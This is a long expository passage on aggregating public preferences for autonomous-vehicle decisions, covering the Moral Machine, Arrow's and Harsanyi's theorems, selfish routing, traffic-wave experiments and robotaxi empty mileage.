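The forced choice also gives users no way to say that age should not count. Over many scenarios, the choices of a user who believes this will show no preference between young and old, so the average will reflect only the users who do have a preference. An effect of 49 points could mean that nearly everybody leans towards the young, or that half the users always spare them and the other half think age is irrelevant, which would be a serious disagreement about principle.

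### From answers to a formula

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the Moral Machine's data into a decision rule. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. Their system describes each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many women, children or dogs it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It then estimates a weight *β* for each number, separately for every voter:

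score of an outcome = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₂₃*x*₂₃

The model assumes that a voter usually, but not always, chooses the outcome with the higher score. If two outcomes have equal scores, the voter is equally likely to choose either. If one scores a point higher, the voter chooses it about 84% of the time. The computer looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

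Finally, the system averages all the voters' weights in advance, because a car about to crash has no time to consult a million models. In an emergency, the car would score the available outcomes with the averaged weights and choose the highest-scoring one. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

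The researchers tested the averaging by comparing its choices with those of a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but the test doesn't show that the individual models were right. The typical voter answered about 14 questions, and many different sets of 23 weights would fit 14 answers equally well. When the researchers simulated voters with only ten weights, using 30 answers from each, they found the right winner 84.3% of the time. They suggest remedies such as asking each person more questions or using one voter's answers to learn about others.

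The average also gives more influence to voters who answer consistently, although nobody decided that it should. The model assumes that everybody's choices are equally random, so if two voters have the same priorities, it gives larger weights to the one who answers more consistently. Those larger weights then have more effect on the average.

### How averaging treats a minority

An average can also give a minority less than its share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simple population with two groups, each of which agrees internally. They represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, so that a wider angle between the arrows means more disagreement. If the angle is *φ* and the minority is a fraction *α* of the population, the averaged arrow points at an angle *δ* from the majority's, where

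tan *δ* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*)

The minority then gets its way in a fraction *δ*/*φ* of the cases on which the groups disagree. The table gives the results for a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |

The minority therefore loses the most influence when the groups disagree most, which is when it most needs protection. If cyclists are the 30%, they could lose seven out of eight disputes under a formula that looks democratic because it averages everyone's weights.

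These figures assume honest answers, but the majority could do better by exaggerating. At 90°, reporting an arrow tilted about 25° further from the minority's would put the average exactly where the majority wants it. The minority could exaggerate in return, and the reports may never settle. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the reports do settle, the majority wins every dispute. Ordinary voters are unlikely to coordinate so precisely, but a campaign could tell its supporters how to answer.

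One way to remove the incentive to exaggerate is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's preferences. A minority of 30% would then win 30% of disputes on average. But if each car drew its own voter, two identical cars might behave differently at the same junction, and other road users could not learn what to expect. If one voter's preferences governed a whole fleet, the minority would win either every dispute or none.

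### Asking about ordinary driving

A preference between killing a boy and killing a woman does not help a planner decide how long to wait at a junction, but the same method could be used with everyday choices. In the invented left turn, if the only delay in the formula is the passenger's, someone who prefers creeping forward to both waiting and going at once gives braking a weight between 0.75 and 3. Asking more questions with different delays would narrow the range.

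The survey behind the Munich planner's weights was about how to share risk, and the Law Commission asked in its consultation about speeding and mounting the pavement. Consultation replies help identify where people disagree, but they do not give a planner any weights.

Questions about ordinary driving avoid the artificial certainty of the Moral Machine and describe situations people have experienced. But people's answers still depend on which role they imagine themselves in. Suppose a woman sincerely sets the weight on braking at 1 when she imagines being the passenger and at 4 when she imagines being the oncoming driver. The vehicle would creep at the first weight and wait at the second. A survey could ask her to choose without knowing which of the two she would be, but people may find that hard to imagine, and reading about a twelve-second wait doesn't feel the same as sitting through it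 in a car.

### A vote without a winner

Even if everyone's preferences were clear, a vote might not produce a decision. Suppose a city asks three equally large groups whether robotaxis should favour their own riders, cyclists or buses when road space is short.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Riders | Cyclists | Buses |
| 2 | Cyclists | Buses | Riders |
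| 3 | Buses | Riders | Cyclists |

Riders beat cyclists by two to one, because groups 1 and 3 prefer them. Cyclists beat buses by two to one, and buses beat riders by two to one. Whichever priority the city adopts, two-thirds of its people would prefer the same alternative. If the city holds two votes in a row, the option it leaves out of the first vote wins the second, so the official who sets the order decides the result.

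The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions he set for any method of combining individual rankings into a collective one:

- The result must be an ordering of the options and never a cycle.
- The method must work whatever rankings people have.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so must the collective ranking.
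- No one person's preferences may always prevail.
- The collective ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the first condition, as the example above shows. Giving points for each place in people's rankings avoids cycles but fails the last condition.

That last condition matters for a planner because its options change from moment to moment. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example that applies well to driving. Imagine five manoeuvres, *u*, *v*, *w*, *x* and *y*. Half the voters rank them *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and the other half *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. With four points for first place, three for second and so on down to zero for last, *x* beats *y* by 6 to 5. Suppose a parked van then makes *u* and *v* impossible. With only three manoeuvres to rank, *y* beats *x* by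 3 to 2. The car switches from *x* to *y*, even though no voter has changed their mind about either and neither *u* nor *v* was going to win.

Their own system avoids this problem because it replaces the voters with one set of averaged weights and scores each outcome independently of the alternatives. It can do this because it uses estimates of how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, which the rankings in Arrow's theorem don't include. The drawback is that it has to treat one voter's strength of preference as comparable with another's.

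### Questions with answers on one scale

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must work for any rankings. Some driving questions are easier because people's preferences follow a pattern. For example, each person may have an ideal gap for a vehicle to leave behind the car in front, and like other gaps less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting cannot produce a cycle when everyone's preferences have this form.

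Suppose that five people want gaps of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 seconds. The middle value, 2 seconds, would win a vote against any shorter gap, because the three people who want at least 2 seconds would vote for it. It would also win against any longer gap, because three people want at most 2 seconds. The middle value is also hard to manipulate. If the person who wants 3 seconds claims to want 8, the average rises from 2 to 3 seconds, but the middle value stays at 2.

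Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the options in a voting cycle cannot be lined up so that everybody's preferences have a single peak. Riders, cyclists and buses don't fall along a scale. Following distance does, but people's preferences about it may still have more than one peak. A passenger who hates other drivers cutting in might most want a gap too short for anybody to enter, then one so long that a car could enter without making the vehicle brake, and like a medium gap least.

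If a city splits a complicated question into simple ones and holds a separate vote on each, the result can be worse for everybody than an available alternative. Suppose there are three proposals for robotaxis: to leave cyclists more room, to let buses pull out, and to wait longer for pedestrians. Each would benefit a different one of three equally large groups by the equivalent of three minutes a week per person, and make everybody in the other two groups worse off by the equivalent of one minute. Each proposal loses by two votes to one. Yet adopting all three would give every person a net gain of one minute a week, so rejecting them all is not Pareto-optimal.

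### Harsanyi's weighted sum

That example works only if the minutes that different people gain and lose can be set against one another. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up individual preferences in this way. His theorem of 1955 concerns choices between gambles, which suits driving, since every trajectory has uncertain results. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences fit expected utility, which means that one can assign a number (a utility) to every outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average.
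- Society's preferences, or those of whoever decides on its behalf, also fit expected utility.
- If everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

From these it follows that

society's utility = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

apart from a constant that never affects a choice. Here *U*₁ is the first person's utility and *w*₁ is the weight on it.

Because society is indifferent whenever every individual is, its utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and the same must be true of society's utility. A function that always turns halfway points into halfway points is linear, so society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If society also prefers any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights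 are positive.

The theorem gives the engineer's weighted formula a foundation, but it does not supply the weights. A person's utilities describe only their own choices between gambles, and multiplying them all by ten would describe those choices equally well. If that person's weight were also divided by ten, the formula would produce the same decisions. The theorem therefore can't determine how much one person's delay counts against another's fright.

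Scoring everybody on the same scale, from 0 for their best outcome to 1 for their worst, does not solve this, because the vehicle's choice can then depend on which outcomes the scale covers. In the left turn, waiting scores 1 for the passenger and 0 for the driver, going scores 0 and 1, and creeping scores 0.5 and 0.2. Creeping has the lowest total, so the vehicle creeps. But suppose the driver's scale also has to cover being hit from behind after braking, which the driver considers ten times as bad as the braking itself. Hard braking then scores only 0.1, and the vehicle goes at once, even though the driver minds hard braking exactly as much as before.

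Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about individuals is available. According to Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark later objected that Harsanyi had not connected utilities, which represent choices under risk, with how well people's lives go. Greaves defends Harsanyi and denies that well-being has a precise quantity independent of a theory like his. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, also defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being, but the total they derive is still weighted.

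The sum also ignores fairness. Suppose a vehicle must pass close to one of two cyclists, who would be equally affected. If their weights are equal, the total is the same whether the vehicle always passes close to the same cyclist or chooses by a coin toss. Many people would think the coin toss fairer, but Harsanyi's assumptions don't allow society to prefer it. A term for equality of risk, like the one in the Munich planner, doesn't fit into his sum either.

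### Preferences that should not count

All these methods take people's preferences as they are, but a preference can be unjust however many people share it. Moral Machine users were somewhat more likely to spare executives than homeless people, and the preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A planner that used these answers would give the poorest people the least protection. Awad and colleagues don't recommend that. They say policymakers should know the public's preferences but need not follow them.

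In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving prohibited, in its ninth rule, distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rule excludes most of the characteristics that the Moral Machine tested, including age, although users' preferences about age were among their strongest. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status should expect a strong backlash the first time an autonomous vehicle sacrifices children.

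The commission's rules do allow some comparisons. They put human life above animal life, and they leave open whether a vehicle may be programmed to minimise the number of people injured. Under the rules, people who help create a risk on the road may not sacrifice people who don't. For example, a car could not swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander to save its passengers, however many it carried.

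A planner can follow the ban on personal features and still recognise children in order to predict how they will move. A careful driver slows down near a child because the child may run into the road without looking. The ban does forbid the value judgement that an injury to a child is worse than the same injury to an adult. An outside observer may find it hard to tell whether a vehicle is making the prediction or the value judgement, since both make it keep further away from children.

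### Claims of different strength

Weighted sums face another objection, even when everybody's preferences are decent. If a near miss for a cyclist counts as much as 60 seconds of delay, then saving one second each for 61 people in a queue outweighs a near miss. With a larger weight, the same thing happens in a longer queue. Some philosophers think that small benefits to many people should never add up to a reason for endangering one person.

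*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to be harmed. The claim is stronger when the potential injury is more severe. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person. A "moral profile" then determines how the vehicle balances its passengers against everybody else. The vehicle should compare individual claims without adding them together. Public opinion therefore influences the vehicle's decisions through the valences, but other factors matter too.

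They illustrate the theory with a car that can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest rank and the car's own passengers the lowest. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest rank unless its passengers would be at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", the car protects its passengers unless someone of higher rank would be at severe risk. The table shows what the car does at two speeds.

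| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the altruistic car runs over a child and the egoistic one spares the child, because both exceptions apply. Hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic profile switches to protecting them. Hitting the child would put the child at severe risk, so the egoistic profile switches to protecting the child. At the lower speed, neither risk counts as severe, and each profile works as its name suggests. Someone who chose a profile in a survey from its name or a one-line description could easily get the opposite of what they wanted in the worst crashes.

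The theory is also not fully consistent with its own principles. Evans and colleagues compare groups by giving priority to the one with more people of high rank, which brings back the counting they meant to exclude. Their illustrative ranking uses age, although they quote the German ban and accept that it may leave only broad categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. They also discuss how a ranking can create bad incentives. If a vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists chooses the one wearing a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive, riders have a reason not to wear one. Evans and colleagues describe the work as a "what if" study and don't prescribe either profile.

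Their theory applies only when every available action would cause harm or break a traffic rule. In normal driving, they leave the decision to a separate model based on performance and efficiency. A ban on weighing personal features wouldn't settle most ordinary conflicts either. In the left turn, the car can wait, creep forward or go immediately. None of these options discriminates by age or sex or causes a collision, so the choice still depends on the weight given to the oncoming driver's braking.

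## Vehicles that slow down or detour for the sake of all traffic

In the left turn, everyone affected by the vehicle's choice is close to it. When a vehicle chooses a route or a cruising speed, it can also delay people kilometres behind it. A single driver could do little to help them, but a company whose software directs thousands of robotaxis could shorten many people's journeys by sending some of its own passengers on longer routes.

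### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to notice, in 1920, that drivers who each choose the best route for themselves can collectively waste time, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). In the usual version of his example, two roads join the same two places. The long road always takes an hour. The short road is narrow and takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers uses it.

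The short road never takes more than an hour, so nobody has a reason to choose the long one. Everybody therefore takes the short road and spends an hour on it. This is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no one can save time by changing route alone. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. In hours,

average time = *x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1

which is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the other half an hour, for an average of 45 minutes.

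Nobody travels longer than before and half the drivers save 30 minutes, so the equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal. But the optimum doesn't last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the long road can save almost 30 minutes by switching. Each driver who switches slightly delays everyone on the short road. At the optimum, the delays from one switch add up to 30 minutes across all those drivers, which cancels the saving.

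A robotaxi fleet could keep its own cars on the long road while everyone else takes the short one. The table shows the journey times in minutes.

| Fleet's share of the cars | Fleet's passengers | Everybody else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 30% | 60 | 42 | 47.4 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |

All of the benefit goes to people outside the fleet.

### How much selfish routing costs

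In Pigou's example, the total travel time at equilibrium is 60/45, or 4/3, times the lowest possible total. Researchers call this ratio the price of anarchy. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it cannot exceed 4/3 on any network if the time on each road is a constant plus a multiple of the traffic on it. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that two roads are enough to reach this limit. Their proof also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If individual drivers are large enough to affect travel times, the limit rises to 5/2, according to *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020).

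Travel times on real roads often rise more steeply with traffic. If the short road took *x*⁴ hours instead of *x*, everybody would still travel for an hour at equilibrium, but the optimal average would be about 28 minutes, so the ratio between the two would be 2.15. The ratio can grow without limit as the curve gets steeper.

Selfish routing probably wastes much less time in actual cities. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate for Singapore that total travel time under selfish routing is at most 1.11 to 1.22 times the optimum, so perfect routing would reduce it by at most 10 to 18%. The loss also depends on how busy the roads are. With half as many drivers in Pigou's example, selfish routing wastes no time, because it is optimal for everybody to take the short road. With three times as many, the ratio falls to 1.09, because most people have to take the long road whether routing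 is selfish or optimal. Some critics also consider Pigou's network unnatural because it relies on an extreme difference between the two roads.

Adding a road can make everyone's trip longer when each driver picks their own fastest route. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed this with two routes that each combine a wide section, which always takes an hour, with a narrow section that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of all drivers using it. One route starts with its narrow section and the other ends with it. Drivers divide evenly between the routes and take 90 minutes. If the city then opens a link that takes no time to drive from the first narrow section to the second, everybody uses both narrow sections and takes two hours, and nobody can save time by going back to an old route.

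Autonomous vehicles could have a similar effect. Research cited in *The Green Choice* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2019) shows that when vehicles increase a road's capacity by following each other more closely, the average journey can get longer if everyone chooses the quickest route for themselves.

### One controlled car on a ring road

A vehicle can also help the traffic behind it without changing its route. On a crowded road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and cars further back almost stop. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the road and can form without a crash or junction.

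*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people drove 21 or 22 cars around a 260-metre circular track. In each of three runs, a stop-and-go wave appeared within three minutes. One car then tried to hold the average speed of the traffic instead of keeping up with the car ahead. A car that does this covers the same distance in the same time with less braking, and the drivers behind it brake less too.

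In run A, software held a speed that the researchers chose. In run B, a trained driver did the same by watching the speedometer. In run C, the software estimated the average speed from the car's own movement. The table compares averages over all the cars for the first period with a wave and the best period of control.

| Run | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Hard braking, times per car per km | Cars per hour |
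|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The savings in fuel and braking are large and appear in every run, but the evidence that traffic flow increased is weaker. In run A, a setting of 7.5 metres per second produced a flow of 2,085 cars an hour the first time and 1,938 the second. After the driver took back control, the flow rose to 2,133, higher than at any time under the software. The choice of speed also matters. The waves returned when the researchers raised the setting to 8 metres per second, which was faster than the traffic could go.

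Run B showed that a patient human driver can smooth traffic without automation, although this driver had an observer to work out the average speed.

Run C shows why "the sake of all traffic" needs a definition. Its figures imply that, over ten kilometres, each car would use 0.8 litres less fuel but take about 45 seconds longer. A planner that minimised fuel use would smooth out the wave, but one that minimised total travel time would not.

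The track also made it easy for the controlled car to hold a steady speed, because the drivers had only one lane and were told not to overtake. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 10 metres per second and 20 seconds at 5. If the controlled car holds 7.5, the gap grows by 50 metres before it closes again. On a motorway, another driver would probably move into that gap.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

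In November 2022, a group of American universities and carmakers tested the idea on Interstate 24, a four-lane carriageway near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, part of a project called CIRCLES. The fleet consisted of 97 Nissans and a few Toyotas and Cadillacs. More than 150 hired drivers steered the cars, while modified adaptive cruise control managed their speed. Adaptive cruise control normally keeps a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead.

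A central computer combined reports from the cars with commercial traffic data about three minutes old, and sent each car a target speed. Software in each car followed the target as far as the traffic ahead allowed. Along four miles of the road, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle, including those outside the test.

The team chose its software by simulating several versions and comparing the fuel economy of all the vehicles, the number that got through, and their average speed. For stop-and-go waves, the team wanted to improve fuel economy without lowering the other two measures. None of these measures gave special weight to the people in the controlled cars.

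The clearest published effect comes from one Toyota on the morning of 16 November. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that the variance of speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back. On the ring road, the variance fell by 75% to 96%. Comparing cars in front with cars behind is sensible, since both meet the same road at nearly the same time, but a wave can also weaken by itself, and the Toyota result comes from one car on one morning. The 2025 journal version of the paper also reports smoother speeds.

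The effect of the whole fleet is much harder to separate from ordinary variation in traffic. The team expected controlled cars to make up only 1 to 3% of vehicles, and Lee and colleagues did not expect so few to remove every wave. The hired drivers had the special software switched on 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% the next day, as they became more comfortable with it and the data connection improved. A difference in fuel use between those two days could come from the software, the number of cars on the road or how people drove.

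The team also had to calculate fuel use from each vehicle's movements, because it could not measure the consumption of thousands of other people's cars. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) notes that the project's results depend heavily on these calculations, and that the project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10%. Halving the variance of speed behind one car doesn't show that traffic on the whole road came close to that goal.

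Researchers also can't tell from smoother speeds how many drivers moved into the gaps. Stern and colleagues had warned that large gaps might encourage lane changes, and one of the controllers in Nashville was trained with a penalty for exceeding a maximum gap. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that drivers will overtake less if the controlled car responds to the traffic behind it, but it models only a single lane and leaves overtaking to later research. The cameras on Interstate 24 recorded every vehicle's path, so researchers could count the drivers who cut in. If each one delayed the passenger by two seconds, ten would cause a delay of 20 seconds. That is a small delay for a smoother road, though the people behind would get most of the benefit.

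Automated speed control does not necessarily smooth traffic. Lee and colleagues observe that commercial systems concentrate on safety and the driver's comfort. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) takes lines of 24 human-driven cars following a leader, replaces all 24 with a model of commercial adaptive cruise control, and calculates the additional fuel and emissions. The comparison suggests that ordinary adaptive cruise control can make traffic waves worse, although every automated car in it has the same settings, which makes the traffic less varied than on a real road.

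### Steering riders with prices

Bıyık and colleagues propose a way to move traffic towards the system optimum without ordering anybody to detour. A robotaxi service offers each rider several routes with different journey times and prices. Riders can also decline and walk. People driving their own cars take whichever route is quickest. The planner sets the prices to minimise

cost = average travel time − *θ* × number of cars per second on the roads

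where *θ* is the weight on carrying more people. The service must also earn a minimum profit and offer everybody the same routes at the same prices.

The researchers simulated a network of four roads with 0.4 human-driven cars per second and enough demand for 1.2 robotaxis per second. The results depended heavily on *θ*.

| *θ* | Average travel time | Share of robotaxi demand served |
|---|---|---|
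| 1 | 90 seconds | 3% |
| 20 | 97 seconds | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 111 seconds | Nearly 100% |

Even the last of these averages is lower than the 126 seconds of the best pattern in which everybody routes selfishly. But the planner achieves the lowest average by charging so much that almost nobody rides. Judged by that average alone, the result looks like a success because the people who gave up and walked aren't counted.

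Bıyık and colleagues then asked 21 people in the United States, Turkey, Brazil and Singapore 40 questions each about which route they would take at given prices. From the answers, the software estimated how each person traded time against money, and set prices for five more networks. When the same people chose routes at those prices, the calculated average travel time was 44 to 50% lower than under the best selfish pattern in three networks, and 4 to 5% lower in the other two. On one network with short roads, many more people than expected preferred to walk, and the service earned about a third of the predicted profit.

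This shows that prices could shift riders' choices in useful ways, but nobody in the study paid a fare or sat in traffic. The model also assumes that robotaxis follow one second behind the car ahead and that human drivers follow two seconds behind. The safe gap in the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is 1.7 seconds, so a fleet that followed that rule would add much less capacity. Finally, the model assumes a benevolent planner, but a company that knew how much each rider would pay to save ten minutes could use the same information to raise its profit.

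### Delaying a passenger for strangers

A taxi passenger normally expects the driver to take the quickest reasonable route. Passengers would find it hard to tell a human driver who took a longer route to help other motorists from one who wanted a higher fare. If a robotaxi charged by the minute or the kilometre, its passengers would lose time on such a detour and also pay more for it.

Drivers already accept some delays for other people's benefit. A traffic signal on a motorway slip road holds back joining cars so that those already on the motorway keep moving, and nobody asks the waiting drivers for consent. But a public authority sets those signals, and they apply to everyone who uses the road. A company that secretly detoured its own passengers would burden only the people who had trusted it to get them somewhere.

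The company would also lose customers if they found out about the detours. Detours create a milder version of the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found with cars that sacrifice their passengers. In Pigou's example with a 10% fleet, everybody would like the fleet to take the long road, but each of its passengers would arrive six minutes sooner in another company's car. A company that detoured its cars openly would therefore need either a rule that also bound its competitors or a discount that made the detour worth accepting.

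Smoothing stop-and-go waves is easier to justify than a detour. A passenger who loses a few seconds and gets a gentler ride has little reason to object, so a general notice in the terms of service may be enough. But passengers should be able to refuse a ten-minute detour before the trip begins.

### Discounts, tolls and refunds

In Pigou's example, no driver's trip takes longer at the optimum than at equilibrium. That changes if the long road takes 72 minutes. At equilibrium, everybody still uses the short road and takes an hour. At the optimum, 60% of drivers use the short road and take 36 minutes, while the other 40% use the long road and take 72. The average falls to 50.4 minutes, but the drivers on the long road take 12 minutes longer than they would if everyone drove selfishly.

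Drivers on the short road could compensate those on the long road. Each saves 24 minutes, so if each gave up the value of 8 minutes, that would exactly cover the loss of those on the long road and leave each short-road driver with a gain worth 16 minutes. For riders, the discount in a scheme like that of Bıyık and colleagues works this way. But most of the gain may go to people in their own cars, who pay the service nothing.

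A toll can reach those drivers. If everybody values time equally, a toll on the short road worth 36 minutes produces the optimal split, because the 36-minute journey plus the toll then equals the 72-minute journey on the long road. But everybody is now worse off than at equilibrium by the equivalent of 12 minutes, and only the authority that collects the toll gains. If it returns the money equally to all drivers, each receives the value of 21.6 minutes and ends up with the equivalent of a 50.4-minute journey, compared with 60 minutes at equilibrium.

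*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) examines making some roads slower on purpose, a method that needs no money. In Pigou's original example, a city could design the short road's signals so that it takes an hour as soon as more than half the drivers use it. Drivers on the long road would then gain nothing by switching, and the delay would never occur unless one of them did. For any two parallel roads with linear delays, the best such design reduces the worst possible ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19. Half the drivers in Pigou's example would still have the longer journey, but if the same people travel every day, a fleet could rotate its passengers between the two roads.

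### The streets used for detours

All these calculations leave out the effects on people who live along the route. Suppose that sending 200 cars an hour down a residential street saves each car 30 seconds. Total travel time falls by 100 minutes for every hour of traffic, but the street has an extra car every 18 seconds. The residents get more noise and exhaust fumes and have more reason to keep their children indoors.

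Adding the residents' own travel time would still leave the detour looking worthwhile. If 40 people an hour each waited ten seconds longer to cross the street, the total would rise by less than seven minutes. To account properly for the residents' interests, a planner would need a separate weight for noise and danger, or a constraint that kept through traffic off the street. The constraint would add 100 minutes an hour to drivers' total travel time, and the city would have to decide that a quiet street was worth the extra time.

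Human drivers with navigation apps also cut through residential streets when it saves them time, so this problem isn't limited to planners that aim for the system optimum. A city that could direct a fleet's routes might protect those streets better than it can now, because it would instruct one company instead of thousands of drivers.

### Whose minutes count for more

Minimising total travel time treats everyone's time as equally valuable. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a business executive who would pay to reach the office quickly and a graduate student who would rather arrive later and save a few dollars. Suppose half the drivers in Pigou's original example would pay $40 to save an hour and the other half $10. The table shows the journey's average cost when time is valued at those rates.

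| Who takes the short road | Average time | Average cost of time |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 60 minutes | $25.00 |
| Only those who would pay $10 | 45 minutes | $22.50 |
| Half of each group | 45 minutes | $18.75 |
| Only those who would pay $40 | 45 minutes | $15.00 |

The last three patterns have the same total travel time, but their costs differ by up to $7.50 a person. Any toll between $5 and $20 on the short road would produce the cheapest pattern, because saving half an hour is worth $20 to one group and $5 to the other.

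But what people would pay also depends on how much money they have. A cleaner who will lose a shift by arriving late may need the short road more than an executive who is late for a routine meeting, and still be unable to outbid the executive. A planner that minimises the cost of time in dollars would therefore regularly send poorer people the long way round. Minimising total minutes instead avoids this bias, but gives urgent and leisurely trips the same weight.

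A city could give every resident the same number of fast trips each month, to use when being late would matter most. Residents would reveal which of their own journeys were urgent without having to outbid anyone richer. But if they could sell the trips, the poorest residents would be the most likely to sell them, and the richest would again get the fast trips.

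## Robotaxi fleets and the goals of a city

A company that runs thousands of robotaxis decides not only their routes but also how many cars to put on the streets, where they wait between trips and what they all do when something unexpected happens. Riders judge the service by how soon a car arrives and how the trip goes. Everyone else shares the streets with the fleet all day, including when its cars are empty.

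### Forty million empty miles

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage to its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a passenger. They drove the other 40 million or so miles empty, an average of 2.9 empty miles per trip, compared with 3.4 miles carrying a passenger.

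In the first month, the cars had a passenger for only 36% of their miles. As the service grew, empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8. A larger fleet usually has a free car closer to the next rider, and the share of miles driven to pick-ups declined slowly. But the share driven while repositioning or waiting for a request followed no clear trend, and the share with a passenger has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025. Growth alone may therefore not reduce empty driving much further.

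Riders benefit from these miles because a car that keeps moving towards likely customers reaches them sooner. Argonne National Laboratory's *Rideshare Empty VMT Reduction* describes a simulation of ride-hailing in Austin, Texas. Parking between trips instead of cruising cut empty miles by 25% in dense areas but made riders wait 18% longer. A company that competes on waiting times therefore has an incentive to let its cars cruise, and its riders have little reason to object.

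Whether a robotaxi adds to traffic depends on how its passenger would otherwise have travelled. The table applies Abdelhalim's averages to one trip, for which the robotaxi drives 6.3 miles in total.

| What the trip replaces | Miles driven without the robotaxi | Miles the robotaxi adds |
|---|---|---|
| A walk, a bus ride or no trip at all | 0 | 6.3 |
| A drive in the passenger's own car | 3.4 | 2.9 |
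| A ride with a human driver, 40% of whose miles are empty | 5.6 | 0.7 |

The last row uses an estimate, cited by Abdelhalim, that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger. Robotaxis are therefore about as wasteful as ride-hailing, the service they most resemble, and much more wasteful than the bus. The mileage reports don't record which of these kinds of trip Waymo rides replaced.

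### The dispute over New York

New York City has no driverless taxis, and Waymo's permit to test there with a safety driver expired in March 2026. In July 2026, Hunter College and Open Plans, a group that campaigns for less driving, published a study of how a robotaxi service would affect the city. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, while New York's Ubers, Lyfts and similar cars drive 0.49. Waymo's cars therefore drive a total of 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger, 14.8% more than the 1.49 miles for the New York cars.

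Total miles driven per passenger mile are 14.8% higher, and empty miles per passenger mile are 45% higher. Streetsblog NYC mistakenly reported the 14.8% as the increase in the rate of empty driving.

Abdelhalim's totals imply 0.87 empty miles per passenger mile, rather than the New York study's 0.71. Much of the gap probably comes from the early months in his data, when most of the driving was empty. The ratio has recently levelled off at between 0.75 and 0.82. The New York figure, which corresponds to a passenger share of 58%, may come from a later period or leave out some of the empty miles that Abdelhalim counts.

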